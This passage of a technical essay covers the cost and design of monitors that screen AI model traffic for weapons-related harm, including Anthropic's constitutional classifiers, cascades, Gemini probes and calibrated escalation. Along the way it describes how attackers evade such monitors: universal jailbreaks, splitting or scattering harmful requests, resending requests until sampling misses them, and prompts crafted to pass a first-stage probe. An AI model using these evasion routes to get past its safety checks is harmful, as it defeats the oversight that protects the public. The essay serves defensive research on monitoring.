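In the cost rule, a check prevents at most one loss. A GWP-ASan report is worth more because developers can fix the bug for every user. Deming (1971), in *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, cautioned that such a calculation finds the best policy only for the conditions assumed, and that changing the conditions may be better. In his example, the calculated best workload for an inspector was 60 items a day, and it tripled after the company improved supervision and the physical set-up.

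Repairs change the case for sampling. Suppose that new flaws appear at a rate of λ (lambda) per request. Each flaw goes on causing harm until the monitor first catches it, and engineers then repair it at once. An average flaw causes about 1/(fr) harmful cases, so the cost per request is fc + λH/(fr). The first term rises with f and the second falls, and their sum is lowest at

f = √(λH / (cr)).

The best sampling rate is about 7.5% with one new flaw in every 100 million requests, a loss of $100 per case and the same monitor as before. The best rate rises with the loss, and the operator should check every request once the loss reaches $18,000 per case. This result depends on flaws recurring often and engineers being able to repair them quickly. If a repair takes a month, the harm continues for that month at any sampling rate.

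### Sampling by account or by request

Harmful requests are often not independent, since one person may send many of them. This makes it important whether the operator samples requests or whole accounts. Suppose that 1,000 accounts each send 50 harmful requests, and that all accounts are equally busy. A service with a recall of 0.9 can read a random 5% of requests, or it can read everything from a random 5% of accounts. The number of checks is the same, but the results differ:

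| | 5% of requests | 5% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Accounts with at least one catch | about 900 | about 50 |
| Catches per account caught | 2.5 | 45 |

Sampling by request is much better at finding repeat offenders when each harmful request is recognisable by itself. It does badly when the harm is visible only across several requests, as when someone splits a dangerous question into five innocent-looking parts. A 5% sample of requests has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of including all five parts, while a 5% sample of accounts has a 5% chance. Sampling whole conversations works as well as sampling accounts if all five parts occur in one conversation, but not if the user spreads them across several. An operator that keeps records can also sample requests and read an account's history whenever a sampled request looks suspicious.

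Sampling by account also weakens the evidence from a clean result. If 50,000 harmless requests came from 500 accounts, the rule of three applies to the accounts, so up to 0.6% (3/500) of all accounts could still be sending harmful requests.

If the operator picks the accounts once and never changes them, 95% of users will never be checked. Android avoids this by making a new random choice whenever a process starts. With GWP-ASan active on 1% of launches, an app that starts 100 times has a 63% chance of running with it at least once. Choosing whole processes also frustrates users less, because an app with a frequent bug doesn't crash on every launch.

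### Attackers and losses without a price

Attackers, unlike ordinary bugs, can respond to the sampling rate. If an operator finds a harm rate of one in a million and stops checking because of Deming's rule, the rate may rise once people notice. The checks may have been what kept it low. Closing an account at the first detection is a weak deterrent under 5% sampling, since the attacker gets about 21 harmful answers on average first. If those answers are worth more than the cost of opening another account, the attacker will continue.

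KFENCE, the Linux kernel's version of GWP-ASan, guards at most one allocation every 100 milliseconds by default, so a malicious program can't slow the machine by triggering extra checks. But this means KFENCE guards a smaller share of allocations when activity is heavy, just as Dapper's adaptive sampling records a smaller share of requests when traffic surges. At 1,000 allocations a second KFENCE guards at most 1 in 100, and at a million a second at most 1 in 100,000.

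Some losses, such as deaths or the release of a dangerous pathogen, have no agreed dollar value, but even a rough figure may settle whether to check. For a loss of $1 billion, the $0.0002 check pays for itself if more than about one request in 4.5 trillion is harmful, and no affordable sample could show that the rate is lower than that. If the operator treats the loss as unlimited, the rule justifies paying any price for any check that sometimes works, so it can't help in choosing between monitors. The operator then has to decide how much risk to accept and find the monitor that meets that limit at the lowest cost.

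Software developers face a milder form of this choice. AddressSanitizer, a related tool, checks every memory access but makes programs run at about half speed. LLVM recommends it over GWP-ASan for testing and wherever guaranteed detection matters more than the slowdown.

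## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: checking every exchange at a falling cost

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs a blocking monitor to stop them from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The harm this help could cause has no agreed monetary value. The monitor checks every exchange (a user's prompt and the model's answer). Anthropic's first published design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, the company put the added cost at about 1%, with the monitor still checking every exchange.

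*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first design, which is meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model into answering questions it would normally refuse, and a universal one works on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable answers at most of them.

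### Training a classifier from written rules

The first design has two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Both are language models that Anthropic retrained to recognise harmful text. The training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals.

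A language model that was not trained to refuse requests then writes thousands of prompts and answers for each item on both lists. Other software translates these examples, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results and on harmless text from contractors. To cover a new danger, Anthropic adds a rule and generates new examples.

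In one test, adding examples of permitted topics improved detection by more than 40% at the same rate of false alarms, probably because the classifiers learned the boundary between permitted and prohibited topics more precisely.

### Checking an answer while it streams

The prompt classifier evaluates the whole prompt once. The output classifier's task is harder because users see the answer as the model generates it. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops streaming the answer. The classifier keeps its computations for earlier tokens, so each new token needs only one more pass.

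Each training answer has a single label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let p_t be the classifier's estimate after t tokens. The simplest training method penalises the difference between p_t and y at every token. In use, however, one estimate above the threshold is enough to end an answer, and the software can't undo that decision. The score that counts is therefore the highest so far:

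max(p_1, p_2, …, p_t).

Training on this maximum alone is unstable because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues start with the simple method and shift gradually to the maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

Longer answers give the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Answers averaged 607 tokens in a sample of Anthropic's traffic. If each token independently had a probability q of setting off a false alarm, the chance of stopping a harmless answer of that length would be 1 − (1 − q)^607. To keep this at 0.1%, q would have to be about 1.6 in a million. The real requirement is looser because neighbouring tokens get similar scores, but a monitor that checks every token still needs steadier scores than one that judges the whole answer once.

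Streaming also reduces accuracy somewhat. In tests, a classifier that gave its verdict as the next word of a text did better than the token-scoring design. Sharma and colleagues kept token scoring for answers because it was simpler to combine with streaming.

Users can also read whatever appears before the cut-off. In a test with 10,000 automatically generated attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the text released before the cut-off was already harmful. When people attacked an early version, a software fault caused a larger leak because the service didn't act on the output classifier's verdict at once. It kept sending up to 128 tokens, about a fifth of an average answer, after the classifier had flagged the answer. One attack looked universal until Anthropic traced its success to this fault.

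Anthropic still checks answers as they stream. Its developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, says these classifiers are always on and can end an answer partway through. The developer's program must then remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, clear the conversation, or send the request to another Claude model.

### What the first design cost and how it held up

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the best-known figures come from different ones. One version was a prototype that favoured safety over usefulness. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a single attack that got the model to answer all ten test questions, even in half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it could not have served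 as a product.

The improved version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes that increase as not statistically significant.

The false-positive rate is higher than average for chemistry questions. Among users' harmless chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that the model would otherwise have answered. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 26%.

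In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. According to the announcement, participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and 339 of them got past at least one of eight questions. Four people got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, attackers had spent more than 3,700 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, so failing to find one in several thousand hours is weak evidence that none exists.

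Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% overhead by counting the tokens the classifiers would read in a sample of 1,000 exchanges and multiplying the count by Anthropic's price per token. They assumed the output classifier would read each answer once, after it was complete, and did not measure how much longer users would wait.

The average prompt in that sample was 19,323 tokens, about 32 times the length of the average answer. Both classifiers were the same size, so reading the answers accounts for only about 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. The rest came from having a second model read prompts that the main model was already reading.

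### Reusing the model's own computation

Cunningham and colleagues aimed to avoid that duplication in their 2025 study of cheaper monitors. They start from a similar figure, reporting that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger, mid-sized model, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. They looked only at prompts, where the monitor and the main model read the same text.

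One way to reuse the main model's work is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The other way is to retrain a copy of the model's last few layers as a classifier. The copy takes as input the hidden states that the earlier layers have already produced. The model that answers the user keeps its original layers, so the retraining can't affect its answers.

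A probe can score every token, so the designer has to choose how to turn many scores into one. A mean probe averages the hidden states over the whole prompt before scoring them, which lets a long harmless text drown out a short harmful passage. A moving-average probe instead keeps a running score E and updates it with each token's score s:

E_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × E_(t−1).

The prompt's final score is the highest value the running score, E, reaches. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 10 tokens that score 0.9 each, and the rest score 0.1. The plain average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 of a harmless prompt. The running score rises to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 on the first three harmful tokens and reaches nearly 0.9 by the tenth. A single harmless token that scored 0.9 by mistake would raise it only to 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 would therefore flag the passage but not the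 mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues trained these monitors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. They compared detection at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from people who had attacked the earlier classifiers. The moving-average probe and the suffix probe, which reads the model's state after an added question, both did better than a guard model using 2% as much computation as the main model and worse than one using 9%. The mean probe did worse than the smallest guard model, which used 0.6%.

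The best of the monitors that needed little computation retrained a single layer. It slightly outperformed a separate guard model that used 25% as much computation as the main model, while using only 4.25% in an illustrative calculation. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The single-layer monitor did better than much smaller guards only on unfamiliar prompts, and no better on text like the training examples. Cunningham and colleagues think it generalises better because it builds on a larger model. Like the suffix probe, it needs the added question, which can delay the first token. The moving-average probe doesn't cause this delay.

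Nobody had yet tried to defeat these monitors. The human attacks in the test set targeted other classifiers guarding a different model. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might hold up worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. They call for adaptive red-teaming before deployment, in which testers adjust their attacks to the monitor being tested.

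### The average cost of a cascade

An operator who doesn't want to rely on a cheap monitor alone can use it to decide which requests a better one should read. This is a cascade. Let c1 be the cost of the first stage and c2 the cost of the second, both as shares of the main model's computation, and let e be the escalation rate, the fraction of requests that the first stage passes on. Out of N requests, all N pay c1 and e × N also pay c2. The average cost per request is therefore

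c1 + e × c2.

With a probe that costs 0.1%, a guard model that costs 25% and an escalation rate of 4%, the average cost is 0.1% + 4% × 25% = 1.1%. Running the guard model on every request would cost about 23 times as much. The term 4% × 25% has the same form as the budget rule for random sampling, with e in place of f, but here the guard model reads the requests that look most suspicious. The operator controls e by choosing the score at which the probe escalates a request.

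An escalated request still incurs the full cost of both stages, 25.1% in this example. If the second stage delays the answer by 500 milliseconds in a service that normally takes 2,000 milliseconds, the average wait rises by only 1%, but the p99 rises by 25%.

A cascade can also miss a harmful request at either stage. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful requests and the second recognises 95% of those, the cascade stops only about 90%. Designers therefore set the first threshold low and let the second stage clear the false alarms. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, some cascades were slightly more accurate than the second classifier alone, because the two stages made different mistakes and the first screened out many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. An attacker could reverse this advantage by finding prompts that the first stage reliably classifies as harmless, since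 the more accurate second classifier would never check them.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's next design combined these ideas. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the original pair of classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the harm was apparent only when read with the prompt. To address both, Anthropic built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks each new batch of answer tokens in that context. It used 50% more computation than the original pair because a larger classifier now read the answers.

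To reduce compute, Anthropic tried a cascade of two exchange classifiers, and then a cascade with a probe as its first stage. Anthropic's figures for the four designs are below. The company counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computation (original pair = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
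|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cascade formula accounts for the last two cost figures. In the first cascade, the small classifier cost a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was (1/3 + 0.1) × c2, or 0.433 × c2, where c2 is the large classifier's cost. For this to equal 27.8, c2 must be about 64. The first stage then makes up 77% of the total, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report, so even escalating nothing would have saved less than a quarter of the cost. Replacing the small classifier with a probe whose cost is negligible and escalating 5.5% of traffic gives 0.055 × 64 = 3.5, which matches the reported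 figure.

Cascades account for only part of the reduction in computation. The large classifier in these two designs was also a newer model running on better-optimised software, and by itself it would have used well under half as much computation as the first exchange classifier.

### How the probe learned to score unfinished answers

The probe in the final design scores the exchange while the answer is still being generated. Its training labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem when a harmful exchange opens harmlessly. Suppose the same opening occurs in one harmful and one harmless training example. If every token counts equally in training, the probe does best by scoring the opening at 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

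Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one stray token can't flag an exchange. They then weight the penalty at each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score and a positive z means the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than harmless. A token with a score of 4 carries almost 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening low without penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. This suits streaming, where one false alarm ends the answer. Each technique improved detection on its own, and using both worked best.

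The probe reads every layer of the model, and versions that read fewer layers did worse. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, nearly as low a rate as against a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that such a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a guard model with 4 billion parameters.

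When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score combines both monitors' scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the Haiku classifier. The probe and the classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

### Results on live traffic and under attack

Anthropic ran the final design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a monitor scores real requests without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the system would add roughly 1% more computation on traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, a larger model. This fits the earlier estimates, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

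The summary also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this overstates the improvement. The 0.38% was an estimate from 5,000 conversations for a different set of classifiers. When Anthropic measured a later version of the original pair on live traffic, the refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

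Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This was the lowest discovery rate of the four, though it is based on very few cases. If the final design were only as robust as the original pair, there would still be about a 15% chance that testers would find so few of the 14 weaknesses in it, given the number of queries each received. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half the questions between campaigns, and began showing testers sample questions with marking schemes. These changes probably made the later tests harder for the design to pass, which would count in its favour.

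The results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the prize programme found no universal jailbreak against the two-classifier cascade, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic set the questions and graded the answers in all these campaigns. Outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, also attacked versions of the system, but the published rates come from Anthropic's own programme.

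### When the budget covers every exchange

With a compute budget of 5%, an operator could have run the original pair of classifiers on about 21% of exchanges, chosen at random. Nearly four-fifths of harmful exchanges would then have gone unchecked, however good the classifiers were. If the relative compute requirements carry over, the first cascade would have needed about 6.6% to check every exchange, so the same 5% budget would have covered about three-quarters of them. The final design checks every exchange using about 1%. Reducing the compute needed per exchange increased coverage more than any sampling scheme could have, and even one missed case of this kind of harm may be serious.

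Once computation is this cheap, false alarms become the larger expense. In the earlier example of Deming's rule, a check cost $0.0002 and a false alarm $0.10. Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7% to 1%. If the cost of the check fell in the same proportion, it would be about $0.000008. With 0.05% of requests refused, nearly all of them harmless, false alarms would cost about $0.00005 per request, roughly six times as much as the computation.

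Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is more capable of causing harm than earlier models and has stricter filters, which hand flagged requests to a weaker model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that its safeguards fired something like 5% of the time. That is a hundred times the refusal rate reported for Sonnet 4.5, although Fable 5's filters cover more subjects and the user still gets an answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

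Many operators also can't get this saving. A company that rents a model from another firm can't attach a probe to it. It could still build a cascade from two separate classifiers, which cut costs substantially in Anthropic's tests, but it would have to train and maintain both. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends Anthropic's approach of running a light check on everything and an expensive one on whatever the first flags, but notes that most businesses have not made the engineering investment this requires.

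The published figures also don't show whether the design would meet a latency budget, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report computation but not waiting times. If the probe escalates an answer halfway through, the second classifier presumably has to read the whole conversation so far, which averaged almost 20,000 tokens in the 2025 sample. Meanwhile, the software must either pause the stream or let more text appear. The probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges, so even a short pause could raise the p95 latency as well as the p99.

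## Probes for Gemini and calibrated escalation: spending a fixed budget on the doubtful requests

If a cheap monitor flagged 5% of requests and those included 90% of the harmful ones, an expensive check on the flagged requests would catch 18 times as many harmful requests as the same check on a random 5%. Anthropic's cascade escalates the exchanges that look most suspicious. Google DeepMind has tested a cascade that escalates the requests whose probe scores are least certain, and a later method is designed to predict which requests the expensive monitor would classify better than the cheap one.

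### Finding an attack in a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to recognise because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one. Gemini also accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and an attacker can place one harmful request anywhere in that text.

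The team trained most of its probes on about 3,200 short examples. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, because the hidden states no longer fit in the processors' memory. Most probes therefore had to handle long prompts without having been trained on any, and their success depended on how they combined the scores of individual tokens.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. This works well on short prompts, but in long ones the harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack, as they do with a mean probe. If an attack takes up 100 tokens out of 900,000, each of those tokens needs about 9,000 times the weight of a harmless one to make up half of the score.

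Using only the highest-scoring token avoids dilution, but gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. One design took the highest value of each of 20 separately learned scores and added them up. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a single stray token has less influence.

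| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Selected window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
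| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The moving-average probe did well in Anthropic's study of low-compute monitors. In the Gemini study, it caught nearly all the long attacks but raised far too many false alarms.

In the weighted error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. A monitor can therefore have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14% and 21% of these, respectively.

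Kramár and colleagues also used a language model to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The best one had an error of 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's 2.64% to count as better. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

### Escalating the requests the probe is unsure about

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. It treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. Only requests in between go to the language model. Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, checks the highest-scoring requests a second time. Skipping that check saves calls but leaves the probe's false alarms at those scores uncorrected.

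To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by having the language model judge every request in a validation set. They then give requests to the probe instead, beginning with those it scored highest or lowest. At each step they take requests from whichever end of the scale adds the least error per language model call avoided. The total error can fall as they do this, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

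The best cascade with Flash as its second stage made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report in one place that it escalated 8% of requests and in another that it escalated about 3%. They estimate that a cascade can do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

They don't report a comparison with random selection, but their error rates imply one. If Flash judged a random 8% of requests and the probe judged the rest, the expected error would be

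0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%,

which is hardly better than the probe alone. A random mixture always falls between the errors of its two monitors, so it could never get below Flash's 2.04%. The cascade did, because the two monitors make different mistakes and the probe's score gives some indication of where its own mistakes are. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, though, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

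The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worse than Flash as the second stage at every level of cost, even though the cost estimate left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

An operator whose budget falls between two pairs of thresholds can meet it exactly by choosing between the pairs at random for each request. Kramár and colleagues advise caution, because an attacker can keep resending the same request until the random choice lets it through. Any blocking check on a random sample has the same weakness. At a sampling rate of 5%, someone who resends a blocked request has a 95% chance of it going through unchecked.

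### Predicting where a second opinion will help

A doubtful request isn't always worth escalating. If the expensive monitor would be just as wrong as the probe, the call is wasted. And if the probe is confident but wrong, a rule based on doubt never makes the call that would have corrected it. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, therefore escalate requests according to the expected benefit. They call the expensive monitor the expert and define the delegation value of a request as

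v = (probability the expert gives to the correct answer) − (probability the probe gives to the correct answer).

In the experiments, the monitors had to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a bad answer could do real harm. One user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe rated this low-stakes with near certainty, while the expert correctly rated it high-stakes with near certainty, so v was close to 1. A rule based on doubt ranked the request 100th out of 128 for escalation and left it with the probe. In another case, a report on a wrist scan, the probe's low-stakes rating was correct and the expert's confident high-stakes rating was wrong. Here v was −0.95, and escalating the request would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

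Nobody knows the correct answer for a live request, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same hidden states. The software escalates a request when the prediction exceeds a threshold λ, and the expert's verdict replaces the first probe's.

This rule needs only the current request. An earlier method, by McKenzie and colleagues, collects a batch of requests and escalates a fixed number of the most uncertain ones. In a live service, requests would have to wait for the batch to fill, and the method escalates the full number whether or not the expert helps.

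The predictions of v are rough. For a strong expert, their rank correlation with the true values was only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect ordering, but they were still more useful than doubt. Pona and colleagues tested the method on online chats, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. The probes read the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the strong expert was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With up to 35% of requests going to the expert, the method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than McKenzie's.

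The gap grew to 6.6 points when the expert was the small Llama model itself, which was less accurate than the probe on average. The new method found the minority of requests on which this expert helped and escalated only about 35% of requests, even with a budget of 80%. McKenzie's method used the full 80% and was less accurate.

### What the two guarantees promise

A threshold that escalates 30% of last month's requests may escalate 33% of next month's, purely by chance. Pona and colleagues choose λ in a way that limits this risk. They set aside labelled requests that played no part in training and use them as follows:

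1. On one part of these requests, they measure the escalation rate and the error for each of 100 candidate thresholds. They drop any candidate that another one beats on both.
2. On the other part, they test the remaining candidates in order, starting with the one that escalates least. A candidate passes if so few escalations would be unlikely, with a probability of at most δ (delta), supposing its true rate were above the budget.
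3. They stop at the first candidate that fails. Because of this stopping rule, the chance of passing any threshold that breaks the budget stays at or below δ, however many candidates there are.
4. Among the thresholds that passed, they use the one with the lowest error in step 1.

The experiments used about 555 requests for step 2. With a budget of 30% and δ at 10%, a threshold passes if it escalates at most 152 of them, or about 27%. The guarantee requires the margin of three percentage points below the budget, and a larger calibration set would reduce it.

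The result is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set, the long-run escalation rate will stay within the budget. After an unlucky draw, an operator will keep exceeding the budget until the next calibration. The guarantee covers only the average rate, so escalations can still exceed the budget during a busy hour.

Under the second guarantee, the operator instead sets the highest acceptable error, and the procedure looks for the threshold that meets it with the fewest escalations. If no threshold meets it, the procedure returns none.

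Pona and colleagues checked both promises by splitting their data at random 500 times. With a 30% budget and δ at 10%, the full procedure exceeded the budget in 3% of trials with the strong expert and 4% with the weak one. For the second guarantee they required an accuracy of 80% with the strong expert, again with δ at 10%. They compared the procedure with a simpler one that accepts any threshold whose measured accuracy on the calibration data reaches 80%:

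| | With the statistical test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that produced a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Trials that fell short of 80% accuracy on new data | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Average share of requests escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy on new data | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The simpler procedure fails so often because it picks the threshold that reaches the target with the fewest expert calls, and that threshold may have reached the target only by luck. Avoiding this more than doubled the number of expert calls and left the operator with no threshold in a third of trials.

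Both guarantees assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Random splits of one dataset meet this condition, so the trials didn't test what happens when traffic changes. Real traffic changes when a product gains new users or a new jailbreak spreads. An operator can track the escalation rate without labels and raise λ when it climbs, much as Dapper adjusts its sampling rate. But the operator can't detect a fall in accuracy without labeling new requests.

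Overall accuracy is also the wrong target for rare harm. About half of the test conversations were high-stakes, but if only one request in a million is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9999% accurate. An operator could instead calibrate on harmful examples alone and limit the share missed. To show with 90% confidence that the cascade misses no more than 5% of harmful requests, the operator would need at least 45 harmful examples, and the cascade would have to catch them all. That guarantee would hold only for attacks like those in the set.

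### A monitor that grows with the difficulty of the request

A cascade usually needs a second model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build the stages into a single probe. They first average the prompt's hidden states into one list of numbers, z. The new monitor starts with a linear probe's score and can add a term for products of two numbers, so that it reacts when both are high together, then a term for products of three, and so on up to five. To keep this affordable, each term of order k has the form

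λ₁(u₁ · z)^k + λ₂(u₂ · z)^k + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄ · z)^k,

where every u is a learned list of weights and every λ a learned coefficient. The software turns the running total into a probability of harm after each term. It stops once the probability is close enough to 0 or 1, and only doubtful prompts go on to the next term.

Oldfield and colleagues train one term at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed. Stopping after the first term therefore gives exactly the ordinary linear probe, and stopping after any later term also gives a usable classifier. When they trained all the terms together, stopping early gave unreliable classifiers.

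On a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the linear probe had 5,377 parameters and the full monitor had about 1.4 million. The full monitor raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 86.9 to 88.5 out of 100. Accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points for some kinds of harm, such as requests for private personal information. With early stopping, the monitor often scored about as well as the full version but used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

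Early stopping saves almost no computation here. The full monitor performs about 1.4 million multiplications once per prompt, while the Gemma model performs about 27 billion for every token. An operator could run all five terms on every request without noticing the extra computation. Early stopping would matter more if the later stages required as much computation as a guard model.

In the same study, Oldfield and colleagues took monitors trained on one dataset and ran them on others without changing the threshold. The full monitor flagged 8% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and 32% in another. They attribute the low precision mainly to different rules about what counts as harmful. A change of policy could have a similar effect on a live service.

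### When to raise the alarm

So far, the monitor has scored each request once. A monitor that follows a long answer or conversation produces a new score at every step, so it also needs a rule for when there is enough evidence to decide. An early alarm spares the user harmful text and saves the compute needed to generate the rest, but it is based on less evidence.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study the simplest rule, which raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a threshold. They set the threshold by a method called risk control. Suppose the operator will accept false alarms in a fraction ε (epsilon) of safe conversations and has n safe conversations for calibration. If a threshold causes a false alarm in k of them, the operator uses the highest threshold for which

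(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 1,000 safe conversations and a limit of 1%, this allows nine false alarms. A safe conversation counts as a false alarm if any part of it triggers an alarm, so the calibration already accounts for the higher chance of one in longer conversations. The limit holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. A stricter version meets the limit with a stated probability, such as 90%, but would allow only about half as many false alarms in this example.

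Very low limits on false alarms require a lot of data. To hold them to 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's final design, an operator using the averaged method would need at least 1,999 safe conversations with no false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues compared this rule with e-valuator, a sequential test. The test learns how scores typically look at each step in good and bad conversations, and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence is strong enough. On conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, one version of the sequential test caught the largest number of harmful cases. On FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, the simple thresholds caught the most. The simple thresholds raised their alarms earlier on both datasets.

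The pattern was similar when the monitors checked step-by-step maths solutions for mistakes. The simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions after about half the steps. The sequential tests tended to catch more of them but much later, and one version exceeded its false-alarm limit on one of the two models tested.

Some of this difference in timing may arise because Schirmer and colleagues average delay only over the cases a monitor catches. A monitor that also catches cases where the harm appears late will have a longer average delay, even if it is just as quick on the others. The early alarm is probably more useful for a service that streams its answers. A reviewer who reads transcripts afterwards loses nothing by waiting and can use the test that catches more.

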